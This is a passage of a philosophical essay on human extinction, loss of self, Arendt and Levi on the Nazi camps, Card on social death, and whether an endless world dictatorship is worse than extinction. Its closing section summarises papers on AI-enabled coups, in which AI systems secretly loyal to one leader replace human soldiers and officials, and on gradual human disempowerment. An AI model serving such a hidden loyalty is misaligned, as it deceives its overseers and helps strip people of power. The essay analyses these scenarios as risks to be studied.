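All these calculations assume that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anybody. People who hold person-affecting views deny this. On their view, if nobody has children, no one misses out on a life, and the people who do exist got what they wanted.

Finneron-Burns defended a similar position in 2017 using contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle permitting it. She considered four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from existing, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argued that contractualists can admit only the last two, because these give some actual person grounds to object. The war and the device would therefore be wrong, but a childless ending would not be if it harmed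 nobody against their will.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object to the assumption, which they find in both Finneron-Burns and Frick, that merely possible people cannot be harmed by never existing and so have no claim to exist. They suggest that nothing in either philosopher's moral theory rules out such "existential" claims.

Even if they are right, the claims would have to be fairly weak. Otherwise a couple who stopped at two children would wrong the third child they could have had, and then the fourth. The number of possible people, 10^16, would not help much, because contractualists usually compare individual complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. So a single possible person's weak claim to exist would have to outweigh a living woman's objection to a pregnancy she does not want. Person-affecting views also have a weakness. If nobody's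 absence can make an outcome worse, it is hard to explain why a thriving civilisation a thousand years from now would be better than an empty planet.

### The value of humanity itself

Frick argues against extinction without appealing to the claims of possible people. As Mogensen describes it, Frick thinks that humanity is valuable in itself because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and that part of responding properly to this value is caring whether humanity continues to exist. Similarly, someone who loves an old painting wants it to survive, and would not burn it in exchange for two slightly better ones. This would explain why many people want humanity to last without wanting the largest possible population.

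On Frick's account, World A and World B differ in kind. The billion survivors in World A preserve humanity, and ten thousand would too if they could repopulate the Earth. The childless ending also destroys something valuable, even if nobody wrongs anyone.

But humanity as a whole is neither a subject of experience nor a person, so its end is not the loss of a self. A defender of the loss-of-self definition could use Frick's argument to explain why it matters that the loss is universal. Absolute evil would then involve two separate losses, because the victims would lose their selves and the world would lose humanity. The childless ending would involve only the loss of humanity.

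Mogensen raises a difficulty for people who combine Frick's argument with the common intuition that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. The philosopher John Broome has shown that this supposedly neutral addition can cancel out other gains or losses. Three outcomes illustrate the problem, with numbers standing for lifetime welfare.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
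| Ann alone | 5 | Never exists |
| Ann gains and Ben has a modest life | 6 | 1 |
| Equal lives | 5 | 5 |

Equal lives is no better than Ann alone, because the only difference is that Ben exists, which is supposed to be neutral. Equal lives is better than the outcome in which Ann gains, because the same two people exist and welfare is higher in total and more evenly spread. So the outcome in which Ann gains cannot be better than Ann alone. Yet Ann is better off in it than in Ann alone, and Ben's life is worth living, so Ben's supposedly neutral existence has cancelled out Ann's gain.

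Humanity's survival might be like Ann's gain. It may be good in itself, but it requires adding many new people, and if their existence is neutral in this sense, adding them could cancel out that good. Frick's argument would then show that extinction is bad in one respect, but not that it is worse overall than survival.

Mogensen also doubts whether humanity deserves this kind of protection. We are capable of profound evil as well as of science and kindness, and we are destroying other species that may also be worth preserving for their own sake. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that after the Holocaust it would no longer be "a special tragedy if humankind ended". That seems unfair to the victims, who were as human as their murderers. Still, anyone who argues from humanity's capacities must also count its capacity for evil.

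Handfield questions whether a species benefits from lasting longer at all. In one possible human history, a population about the size of New York's lives for a fairly short time, and in another, a population about the size of Swindon's lives for much longer. The same total number of people live in each, and every life in one is matched by an equally good life in the other. Handfield sees no reason to prefer the longer history. A person who dies young misses the later stages of a human life, but a species has no fixed childhood or old age and so cannot die young in this sense. Frick's argument seems to favour the Swindon history, since what we value lasts longer in it. People might disagree about that preference, and it is difficult to see what could settle the matter.

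### Projects that need successors

People have plans that only later generations can complete. The philosopher James Lenman compares the dismay we feel at the thought of imminent extinction to that of a couple who had planned to have children and discover that they cannot. Samuel Scheffler goes further and argues that much of what we do matters to us only because we expect others to live after us and value similar things. A doctor's lifelong work on a cancer treatment that will take forty years to develop matters much less if there will be no patients.

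This harm falls on living people, so someone with a person-affecting view can recognize it. An equivalence theorist can too, because it happens while humanity is dying out and doesn't depend on the value of anything afterwards. Scheffler also makes an argument closer to a further-loss view. He thinks that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last, so we have reason to mind that singing, friendship and jokes would end, even if nobody's plans depended on them.

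The doctor who learns that there will be no more patients has not lost her self. She still has her memories and can make other plans, and other people still recognise her decisions as hers. But she has lost much of the point of her work. If she and everyone else agreed to the childless ending, they accepted this loss in advance, but anyone who had hoped for successors would have a complaint.

Handfield thinks these frustrated projects give us our most powerful reason to keep the species going, but that the reason is mainly partial, meaning it depends on our own attachments and relationships. Humanity will die out eventually, so if we postpone extinction, a later generation will see its projects fail instead of ours. From an impartial point of view, we have only moved the harm. Each last generation still has a reason to postpone the end, because it would benefit and the new last generation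 would not otherwise have existed.

The welfare of generation i, in Handfield's model, is

w_i(n) = p_i + s_i(n)

where n is the number of generations that ever live. The private goods, p, are those that a generation produces and enjoys itself. The shared goods, s, come from later generations that carry on its projects. With invented numbers, suppose that our private goods are worth 40, and that our shared goods are worth 20 if one more generation follows us and nothing if none does. Having successors raises our welfare from 40 to 60. But if the climate has become so hostile that our successors' private goods are worth −30, and they have no successors of their own, their welfare is −30. We would have saved our projects by creating people whose lives were not worth living.

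Handfield expects humanity to face such a conflict if it survives long enough, since the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable and other stars will burn out too. This is no argument for extinction now, because even after a severe war or climate disaster, later generations would probably have some chance of flourishing.

Extinction can be worse if it comes sooner, even though it is inevitable. Every individual dies too, but dying at five is far worse than dying at ninety because of the years lost. Postponing extinction by a thousand generations would give all those people lives, and all but the last generation would have successors. Whether this would make the world better is part of the disagreement about future people. Handfield assumes for the sake of argument that sufficiently good lives do make it better, and concludes that whether extinction would be a catastrophe depends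 on how good those lives would be.

### What survey participants thought

Schubert and colleagues initially found that Parfit's guess about most people's opinions was right. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. The researchers used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and 100 per cent worst then had to say which difference was greater. The researchers counted those who chose the difference between 80 and 100 per cent as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

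The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question. One version was plain, another replaced people with zebras, and a third replaced death with sterility. The other two kept the human deaths, but one reminded participants of the long-term consequences and the other described a very long and happy future that would follow unless everyone died. The researchers repeated all five versions with 855 Americans, and the plain and happy-future versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the percentage of those with the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.

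| Version | British sample | US sample | Oxford students | Existential-risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Happy future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

In the British sample, all four changes to the plain version made a statistically significant difference. The American results were similar, except that the effect of sterility narrowly missed significance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people tend to focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences unless prompted to consider them.

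Participants given the happy-future version also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture for ever, which the plain version did not mention. Some may therefore have reacted to the loss of culture rather than the loss of happy people. The happy-future version also stated that humanity would recover if 20 per cent survived, whereas the long-term reminder presented recovery only as a possibility. The results are good evidence that descriptions of the future change people's answers, but they don't show which of the philosophers' reasons changed them.

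The sterility version comes closest to the childless ending because nobody dies early. Even so, fewer than half of the participants in either country found extinction uniquely bad. They may have been thinking of the people who wanted children but couldn't have them because of the catastrophe. None of the five versions described a last generation that freely chose to have no children, so the survey doesn't test the case that best separates extinction from harm to the living.

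More recent surveys, which did not repeat Parfit's comparison, also found that most people think extinction would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 69 per cent of 185 Americans, 70 per cent of 143 Chinese participants and 66 per cent of another 251 Americans considered it a bad outcome. Between 21 and 27 per cent in each group thought it neither good nor bad. Schubert and colleagues had earlier found that 78 per cent of 183 Americans considered it bad, but their question did not offer a neutral answer.

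Most participants in Coleman and colleagues' research imagined extinction as a catastrophe with great suffering. They thought a painful extinction was worse than a painless one, but on average they considered even a painless one bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. Human progress and future generations would also be lost in the childless ending, even though nobody's self would end early.

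## The concentration camps: Arendt on people made superfluous

Philosophers have to argue about human extinction with imagined cases because it has never happened, but survivors of the concentration camps described what went on in them. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), Hannah Arendt argued that the people who ran the camps of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made their prisoners superfluous as human beings, and that this was worse than murdering them.

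Arendt was a German Jew who had emigrated to the United States. According to The New York Review of Books, she first heard about the death camps in early 1943, but for six months she and her husband could not accept the reports because the killing served no military purpose. Her later account also starts from the camps' lack of practical purpose. They made little economic sense, since people could have done the same work better and more cheaply under other conditions. The Nazis still built extermination factories and transported millions of people in the middle of the war, despite shortages of building materials and railway wagons.

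Arendt concluded that totalitarian rulers used the camps as laboratories to test their belief that everything was possible, even changing human nature. They wanted people whose reactions were so predictable that any one of them could replace any other. Arendt compared such a person to Pavlov's dog, which learned to eat when a bell rang instead of when it was hungry. The obstacle was spontaneity, by which she meant the power to begin something new that a person's surroundings do not explain. This power is close to what makes someone a free agent, and so a "self" in the fullest sense.

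### Three steps

The first step was to kill the juridical person, meaning someone who has legal rights and whom a court may punish only for a definite offence. The Nazis deprived Jews of their nationality, so that no state protected them, and kept the camps outside the ordinary prison system, so that a Jewish shopkeeper sent to one had no charge and no release date. Criminals usually reached the camps only after serving their prison sentences, because the regime did not want a camp to become the predictable penalty for a crime. They formed a kind of aristocracy among the prisoners, partly because they knew why the police had arrested them. People who had done nothing fared worst. Arendt thinks that arbitrary arrest also destroys the rights of everyone outside the camps, since obeying the law protects nobody if the police arrest people regardless of what they have done.

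The second step was to kill the moral person by making conscience and solidarity useless. If a prisoner died for refusing an order, nobody outside would hear of his example, and his family might never learn whether he was alive. Earlier persecutors had at least let people remember the dead, as the Romans let Christians write about their martyrs. The SS, which ran the Nazi camps, also made prisoners do much of the administration, so some had to choose whether to send friends or strangers to their deaths. A man might kill himself rather than betray his friends, but not if the Nazis would then murder his wife and children. Arendt mentions a Greek mother whom the Nazis told to choose which of her three children they would kill.

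Some solidarity survived in the camps. The Primo Levi Center's *Lagersprache* describes a friend in the camp as a miracle, but notes that Primo Levi, an Italian chemist who survived Auschwitz, shared with his friend Alberto.

The last step was to destroy individuality. This began on the way to the camps, when guards packed hundreds of naked people into a cattle truck for days. On arrival they shaved the prisoners' heads and put them in camp clothing, and later they tortured them in ways that would not kill them quickly. Arendt calls the prisoners who came out of this process "ghastly marionettes with human faces". In the early Nazi camps, the torturers were mostly members of the SA, the party's original paramilitary force, who often resented their victims for being richer or better educated. Arendt considers this resentment the last trace of understandable human feeling in the system. The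 SS replaced it with a cold routine that perfectly normal men could be trained to carry out.

As evidence that the camps destroyed individuality, Arendt points out that there were hardly any serious revolts and that very few of the condemned tried to take an executioner with them. This does not prove her claim. If resistance would get a man's family killed, he may submit for their sake, and someone who weighs such reasons is still a person. Starving people may also be too weak to fight. Arendt herself writes that under normal conditions spontaneity can never disappear entirely, because it is bound up with being alive, and that totalitarian states never completely succeeded in making people superfluous.

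### Living corpses and superfluous people

Arendt calls the victims of all three steps "living corpses". They have no rights, cannot act on their consciences and no longer differ from one another in any way that matters to the people in charge. The rest of the world treats them as if they were already dead.

Arendt distinguishes making people superfluous from exploiting them. A slave owner exploits a slave, but the slave has a price, so the owner loses something if the slave dies. A camp prisoner, she observes, had no price, because the guards could always replace him. Richard Bernstein, in a lecture published by Public Seminar, quotes a 1951 letter on this difference from Arendt to her former teacher, the philosopher Karl Jaspers. Using people as a means to an end, she wrote, offends against their dignity but leaves their essence as humans untouched. They become superfluous as human beings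 only when they are entirely predictable. She linked this to a delusion of omnipotence, since if one man could do everything, there would be no reason for anyone else to exist.

"Superfluous" can also mean only that nobody needs a person's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that markets and artificial intelligence also make people superfluous, sometimes for the better, as when machines replace toll collectors who spend their days breathing exhaust fumes. A toll collector who loses his job can still vote, keep his promises and learn the piano, so he hasn't lost his self. Arendt thought the two kinds of superfluousness were connected, because mass unemployment and statelessness had made people readier to accept the camps. But the connection is causal, and many countries have had mass unemployment without building camps.

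Arendt calls murder "only a limited evil". A murderer leaves a corpse and does not pretend that the victim never existed, whereas the camps were meant to wipe out even the memory of the people in them. This comparison mixes two harms, being forgotten and losing one's self. Suppose the police secretly shoot one man and burn every record of him. Another man spends a year in a camp until he can no longer think or plan, and his wife writes to him every week. Nobody will remember the first man, but he was fully himself until he died. The second man has lost his self in the middle sense, though his wife remembers him. The loss-of-self definition applies to both men, but being forgotten adds nothing to the first man's loss of self, because the definition applies to him only because he is dead.

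Arendt claims that the camps could destroy the mind and leave the body alive, but her own account suggests that this destruction was not always permanent. She compares a survivor's return to the raising of Lazarus, and writes that he finds his character unchanged. She says individuality is the hardest part of a person to destroy and the easiest to repair. If so, some prisoners had not lost the capacities that make someone a person. Hunger and terror had stopped them from using those capacities, much as sleep does, though far more cruelly. Their condition would then differ from death, which nobody recovers from. But most prisoners reduced to this state died before anyone could find out whether they would have recovered.

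### What "absolute" means in Arendt

In her preface, Arendt describes the evil of totalitarianism's final stages as "absolute because it can no longer be deduced from humanly comprehensible motives". Later in the book, she says that self-interest, greed, covetousness, resentment, lust for power and cowardice fail to explain it. So "absolute" here means that no humanly understandable motive explains the evil, not that nothing could be worse.

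The difference affects which cases count as absolute evil. If a dictator destroyed everyone's personality because he feared being overthrown, his act would meet the loss-of-self definition, but Arendt's reason for calling the camps absolute evil would not apply, because fear is an ordinary motive. A single camp with a hundred prisoners, however, could be absolute evil in her sense. If a historian discovered a comprehensible motive for the camps, they would no longer be absolute evil in that sense, even though what happened to the prisoners would be just as terrible.

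Her list of motives also leaves out hatred and sincere belief in a murderous theory. She says herself that if the prisoners really were vermin, it would be logical to kill them with poison gas. That premise is false and disgusting, but it gives us some idea of why a person who believed it might act on it. Robert Fine explains in *Evil, Banality of Radical* that people could commit the crimes Arendt had in mind selflessly, out of duty to a movement. These crimes are incomprehensible mainly to someone who expects all wrongdoing to be selfish.

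Arendt's other term, "radical evil", is closer to the proposed definition. The term comes from Immanuel Kant, who used it for the common human tendency to put our own happiness before the moral law. Arendt uses it for something much rarer, which she tentatively links to a system that makes everyone equally superfluous. This is a claim about what people lose, whatever the motive. She also thought this loss was extremely bad, writing that the horror of destroying individuality far exceeds the outrage of the earlier steps. However, she was comparing the stages of one crime, so we can't infer from her remark whether the loss of everyone's self would be worse than, for example, endless torture.

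### Levi on the drowned

Levi described prisoners who seem to match Arendt's living corpses. In Auschwitz slang they were *Muselmänner*, German for "Muslims". According to The Conversation's *70 years on, Primo Levi's If This Is a Man*, they never adjusted to life in the camp and did not survive long. Levi called them "the drowned" and, in a passage Bernstein quotes, described them as "non-men" who marched and worked in silence, too empty to really suffer and too tired to fear death. Levi wrote that if he could put all the evil of our time into one image, it would be an emaciated man with no trace of thought in his face or eyes.

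This image is some of the strongest support for the idea that losing one's self is a separate evil from pain. If Levi was right that such a man hardly suffered any more, someone who measured evil only by suffering would have to say that the man's situation improved as he approached that state. Few people would believe this. The usual explanation would be that he had lost the ability to think, hope and care about what happened to him.

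But Levi was describing these men from the outside. In *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986), he insists that "we, the survivors, are not the true witnesses" (quoted in Word and Silence, *From Primo Levi’s 1986 book, The Drowned and the Saved*, 2019). The typical prisoner did not get out alive. Levi did, partly because he was a chemist, which got him into a special camp for useful workers, as Clive James explains in *Primo Levi’s Last Will and Testament*.

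A man with an empty face might still have been cold, or have thought about his children without having the strength to speak of them. Levi could not know, and neither can we. Calling such a man a non-person is also uncomfortable, because that is how his guards treated him. In the technical sense, he would be a non-person only if he had lost the capacities of a person, and a blank expression is poor evidence of that.

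Survivors were not wrong to speak about the camps. Levi did so in several books, so the headline of a 1987 Los Angeles Times review, *To Survive Was to Lose the Right to Speak*, goes too far. The review praises his earlier books for showing how resilient and creative people could be in the camps. His testimony is therefore evidence both that the camps could come close to destroying a person and that they often failed to do so.

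### Card on social death

Arendt was interested in what happens to each prisoner's power to act. Claudia Card (2003), in *Genocide and Social Death*, considers the relationships that prisoners lost. She defines social vitality as the relationships, among living people and between generations, that create an identity and give a life meaning, and social death as a major loss of this vitality. She argues that social death distinguishes genocide from other mass murders, even when a genocide kills millions.

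Part of Card's argument comes from the law. The United Nations definition of genocide covers acts that need not kill anybody, such as preventing births within a group or forcibly moving its children to another. Other laws already prohibited murder, torture and deportation, so if genocide is a separate crime, it should involve a harm that those laws don't cover. According to Card, this harm falls on individuals because they belong to a group. If soldiers deport a woman from her village, she loses her home, but if they also kill everyone else who shares her language and customs, she has nobody to practise them with or pass them on to. Card therefore counts the Nazi sterilisation programme and the laws that made German Jews stateless as parts of the genocide, not just as preparations for it.

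One objection is that killing is the core of the crime. Card reports that some scholars reserve "genocide" for events that include mass death and call the destruction of a culture "ethnocide", apparently because they think physical death is more extreme. She replies that this is not obvious, though she doesn't claim to have shown that social death is worse. Social death can also make physical death worse, because it takes away the rituals and company that would have made dying more bearable and perhaps meaningful.

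Social death could be what distinguishes genocide even if killing is usually the greater harm. Similarly, fire distinguishes arson from other damage to property, but the worst thing about a particular arson may be that somebody died. The objection that killing is the greater harm has more force against Card's further claim that social death is central to the evil of every genocide. She discusses villages on the Eastern Front where mobile killing units shot everyone without warning. She answers that the villagers had no chance to mourn or to control what happened to them, and that the murders were part of a plan to destroy Judaism as well as Jews. The plan explains why the shootings were genocide, but for a girl who was playing outside an hour before she was shot, the main harm was surely the loss of her life.

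The philosopher Laurence Thomas also objects that American slavery cut slaves off from their ancestors' culture from birth, but the Holocaust did not do this to Jews, because the central traditions of Judaism survived. Card answers that a tradition can survive even when some of its members can no longer take part in it. Many survivors had lost their whole families and villages. Some couldn't have children because of medical experiments in the camps, and some hidden children grew up as Christians and learned late or never that they were Jewish. Someone who remembers a religious festival but has nobody left to celebrate it with has only the memory of that way of life.

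*Social death and the loss of a 'world'* (2017) supports Card using interviews with people from Darfur and the Nuba Mountains in Sudan who had moved to the United States and Britain. Interviews can show that survivors experience social death, but not how it compares with being killed. Schott (2011), in *War Rape, Natality and Genocide*, sees both strengths and limits in the idea of social death, and draws on Arendt to argue that the central harm of genocide is an attack on natality. Natality is Arendt's later term for the human capacity to begin something new, which she connected with birth.

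A person can suffer social death without losing her self. A survivor who has lost her family and village may still remember them and plan a new life, so she is still a person in Locke's sense. If other people treat her as nobody, she has lost some of what makes her a free agent, but she may regain it when she reaches a country that recognises her. A hidden child who grows up happily in another religion may never lose selfhood or agency. Card's argument is therefore good evidence that genocide involves something besides death and pain, but it only partly supports the loss-of-self definition.

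### From radical evil to banality

Jaspers had already warned Arendt in 1946 that treating the Nazis' guilt as beyond all ordinary crime would give them a kind of "satanic greatness". He thought they were banal, like bacteria that can wipe out nations and are still only bacteria. According to Bernstein, Arendt was half convinced. She agreed that one shouldn't make a myth of the horror, but still saw a difference between a man who murders his old aunt and people who build factories to produce corpses without considering whether this is economically useful.

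She came round to his view in 1963, after attending the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who had organised the deportation of Jews to the camps. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, she writes that he left no doubt he would have killed his own father if ordered to. She saw thoughtlessness in him, by which she meant that he could not imagine what he was doing from anyone else's point of view. She did not think this excused him, and she agreed that he should hang. She called what she had seen "the banality of evil", and later told the scholar Gershom Scholem that evil is never radical, only extreme, and spreads like a fungus on the surface.

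The change was smaller than it looks. Bernstein argues that Arendt gave up the word "radical" because it suggests that evil has deep roots, but kept her account of how the camps destroyed people. Her view of the perpetrators was not entirely new either. *Arendt, Eichmann and the Politics of the Past* shows that well before Eichmann's capture in 1960, she saw typical Nazi criminals as normal family men who wanted to get on in their careers.

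Eichmann may have been the wrong man to illustrate Arendt's point. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Excerpts from the Sassen Papers* includes some of what he told a Dutch journalist, a former SS man, in Argentina. Eichmann said he regretted nothing, and recalled telling his men that he would gladly jump into his grave knowing that five million enemies of the Reich had already died. The researcher Bettina Stangneth, quoted in Jews for Justice for Palestinians' *New views of Arendt and Eichmann*, calls his manner at the trial "little more than a mask". This is strong evidence against Arendt's portrait of Eichmann, but it does not show that thousands of clerks and railway officials were fanatics too.

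Whether Eichmann was a fanatic or a careerist, the argument for calling the camps "absolute" becomes weaker, because hatred and careerism are both comprehensible motives. The argument that the camps attacked people's selves is unaffected, since a prisoner loses just as much in either case. A definition of absolute evil based on the outcome therefore doesn't depend on settling what Eichmann was like.

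### From the camps to all of humanity

Arendt thought absolute evil had already appeared in the camps, and she writes that neither suffering nor the number of victims is the issue. She did think that totalitarian rulers needed the whole world. A single person who acts unpredictably threatens total power, and so does a free country next door. An experiment in changing human nature would also need global control before anyone could be sure of the result. These reasons explain why the rulers could not stop halfway, but they do not show that evil becomes absolute only when it reaches everybody.

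Arendt writes that a worldwide victory of the camp system would mean the same inescapable doom for human beings as the hydrogen bomb would mean for the human race. This comparison treats extinction as a separate, parallel disaster. A world of camps might keep *Homo sapiens* going indefinitely. Arendt describes the creature that total domination tries to produce as one whose only freedom would be to preserve the species.

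If the loss of self reached all of humanity, nobody would be left outside to end it or hear about it. The Nazi camps ended because armies came from elsewhere, and survivors then had somewhere to go and people to listen to them. Card notes that many survivors formed strong ties with other cultures. In 1951, Arendt had described the camps as holes of oblivion, where a person could vanish as if they had never lived. By the time she wrote about Eichmann, she had changed her mind. In a passage that LitCharts' *Eichmann in Jerusalem* reproduces, she says that such holes do not exist, because there are too many people in the world and one of them will always survive to tell the story. From June 1942, the Nazis burned bodies and crushed bones to hide the massacres, and they failed. Arendt's reasoning would no longer hold if everyone on Earth had lost their self.

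The perpetrators create a problem for the definition, though. If a worldwide camp held 8 billion prisoners who were no longer persons and 8,000 guards who still were, humanity as a whole would not have lost its self, because the guards would still have theirs. The definition therefore implies that the camp would not yet be absolute evil. It would become absolute evil when the last guard died, but it is hard to believe that a mass murderer's death could make that difference.

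Saying that the guards have lost their selves too does not solve the problem. Arendt writes that the people who ran the system believed in their own superfluousness as much as everyone else's, and did not care whether they lived or died. But believing that one is superfluous is different from having no self. Eichmann explained at length to the policeman interrogating him, a German Jew, why it was not his fault that he had never risen above lieutenant colonel. His grievance shows that he still had memories, plans and a high opinion of himself. *Radical and Banal Evil in Hannah Arendt, Part 1*, from Philosophical Eggs, adds that if the perpetrators had lost their freedom, the courts at Nuremberg could not have held them responsible.

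A better solution is to change "all of humanity" to "so many people that nobody is able and willing to restore the rest". The worldwide camp would then count as absolute evil even while the guards were alive, provided none of them would ever relent. This version also explains why the guards' selves matter, since only someone who can still think and choose could open the gates.

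## A world dictatorship that never ends

A dictatorship could rule the whole world without putting everyone in a camp. People would go to work, fall in love and remember their childhoods, so they would still be persons with experiences. But nobody could start a newspaper, a strike or a church without permission, and there would be nowhere else to go. Such a regime would fall short of what Arendt called total domination, which attacked people's ability to begin anything at all. Even so, some people have thought it would be worse than extinction if it never ended.

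### Survival or freedom

The comparison became urgent in the 1950s, when many people in the West feared they might have to choose between nuclear war and Soviet rule. In *The Future of Mankind* (1958), Karl Jaspers compared the atom bomb, which threatens life, with totalitarianism, which threatens what makes life worth living. He thought people who gave up all freedom to stay alive would lose what made their lives human, so survival could not be the highest good. Free people might therefore be right, in his view, to risk even the destruction of humanity. But he did not recommend a war or believe anyone could settle the matter in advance by calculation. He hoped people would change their way of thinking deeply enough to escape both dangers.

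Jaspers's contrast is fair only if totalitarian rule leaves nothing worth living for. A woman in Stalin's Moscow might be afraid of her neighbours and still love her daughter. Her life would be much worse than it should be, but not obviously worthless.

The writer Irving Kristol had asked whether having no world at all could ever be preferable to some worlds. Worldview's May 1958 editorial, *The Quick and the Dead*, answered that it never could. It argued that a man may choose death for himself only so that others can live, and that the suicide of the human race would leave nobody to benefit. The editorial added that in five hundred or a thousand years it would hardly matter whether the Americans or the Russians had won. This is true only if the winner's regime has ended or become bearable by then. Otherwise, its victory would still matter a great deal to the people living under it.

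Bertrand Russell and the American philosopher Sidney Hook argued about the same choice that year in the magazine *The New Leader*. Russell would risk Soviet domination to avoid a nuclear war, while Hook preferred to risk the war. Their last exchange, in July, consisted of Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats", according to BRACERS's *Record Detail for 84936* (2004), an entry in the catalogue of Russell's papers.

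Russell recalls in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* that Hook thought Russian rule of the world so dreadful that it would be better for humanity to cease to exist. Russell replied that the future is unknown and, as long as people survive, may be immensely better than the past. He pointed to the Mongol Empire, where only a generation separated the times of Genghis Khan, which he calls horrible, from those of Kublai Khan, which he calls admirable. Survival leaves open the chance that a tyranny will end or improve, which extinction rules out. Russell admitted that Hook could have found plenty of counterexamples, and that his own argument appealed to hope rather than to logic.

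Russell's summary makes Hook sound more willing to accept extinction than his own words do. In *The Cold War and the West* (1962), where he referred back to the debate, Hook denied that a nuclear war would probably destroy mankind. He was also convinced that no such war would happen if the free world was prepared to fight one. Disarmament, he argued, would not guarantee survival and could leave the West "both Red and Dead", since the Soviet Union and communist China might later fight each other with nuclear weapons.

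So the two men could have agreed about which outcome was worse and still disagreed about what to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a free future is worth 100, Soviet rule 50 and extinction 0. If armed resistance carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction and otherwise preserves freedom, its expected value is 90. If disarmament removes that risk but brings a 60 per cent chance of Soviet rule, and otherwise preserves freedom, its expected value is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100, or 70. Resistance is then the better policy, even though Soviet rule is much better than extinction. If the risk of extinction were 40 per cent, resistance would be worth only 60, and disarmament would be better.

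Hook also had a moral argument against survival on any terms. He asked why we expected people to die fighting Hitler if fear of a terrible death justifies surrender. Those who died could complain that we now find the evils they fought tolerable. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that no cause is worth dying for. But the soldiers who fought Hitler risked their own lives so that others could live in freedom, and a war that killed everyone would leave nobody to be free. Hook's comparison therefore depends on his belief that a nuclear war would leave survivors.

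Hook's most important disagreement with Russell was about whether a world tyranny would end. Resistance to Hitler drew strength from countries that were still free or hostile to him, and a world dictatorship would have no such neighbours. Hook adds that a communist dictatorship organises its own underground to help it destroy the real one. With a monopoly of nuclear weapons, it could also threaten to destroy any community that sheltered rebels. People who had urged disarmament because nobody could survive a nuclear war would have the same reason to hand the rebels over.

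### Why past dictatorships ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the same problem fifty years later in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He defines totalitarian regimes as those that used terror to remake human nature, like Stalin's, Hitler's and Mao's. They killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but none of the three lasted long. Caplan asks whether they were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

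Caplan thinks it was largely luck that these regimes did not last. Hitler fell only because he lost a war, and Caplan sees every reason to think he would otherwise have stayed in power for life. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died. Their systems changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because people could no longer bear them. Communist rule was very secure while millions were starving, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives. Mikhail Gorbachev's modest reforms got out of hand, and the Soviet Union broke up.

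New leaders lost faith partly because they could see richer and happier countries abroad, and the party's elite saw more of them than anyone else. A regime can hide these countries from its future leaders by closing its borders, as North Korea does. But then it can't borrow foreign ideas, so it falls behind and may eventually become easy to conquer. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, and its officials would have no direct evidence that people could live better. It could stop all change, which is simpler than working out which changes are dangerous.

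This undermines Russell's example. The Mongol Empire improved because one ruler died and a better one eventually came to power, and because there was a world outside it. Caplan suggests that medicine might stop rulers from dying, and that Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if doctors could have kept them in peak condition for ever. Regimes might also use brain scans to find secret sceptics in the party, or genetic tests to exclude people inclined to think for themselves. He thinks that better surveillance of ordinary people would add little, because after Stalin the Soviet government could keep the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the main danger to it came from doubters near the top.

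Caplan's historical evidence supports his view that a world dictatorship could last much longer than past ones, but not that it could last for ever. He concedes that there are few cases, and that the fall of the whole Soviet bloc basically counts as one. Two generals who both believed in the regime might also fight over who should lead it and split the world between them, so that each half would again have a neighbour. Caplan also observes that people in totalitarian countries are afraid to report bad news, which makes their governments worse at foreseeing disasters. That would be a serious handicap for a regime that had to survive every disaster for a million years, and the regime might cause extinction rather than be an alternative to it.

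He estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall in that time, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. The figures are guesses, as he makes clear, but they show how much his argument depends on whether there are countries outside the regime.

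At the end of the chapter, Caplan remarks that an eternity of totalitarianism would perhaps be worse than extinction. His only support is a speech from George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which an official promises a world of ever-increasing pain with no love, art or science. That world might well be worse than extinction, but it is particularly cruel, and Caplan himself expects that drugs or genetic engineering could let a future regime achieve its aims with much less brutality.

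### Power without followers

Dictators have always needed other people, such as soldiers who will fire on a crowd and clerks who will keep the records. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this need. A head of state or the head of an AI company might control systems that did this work and were loyal only to him, perhaps secretly. Caplan's sceptics in the party would then matter much less, because the ruler would hardly need a party. Caplan doubted that any group could use a breakthrough in AI to conquer the world, because modern communications would spread the technology before the group could exploit its lead. Whether he was right depends on how fast the technology improves and how well its owners can guard it.

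People might also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and votes. If machines took over more of what people contribute, those in charge would have less reason to respond to people, and the change could become irreversible even if each step seemed sensible. Both papers describe possible routes to a permanent loss of influence, but neither can show from experience that the loss would be permanent, because nothing like it has happened.

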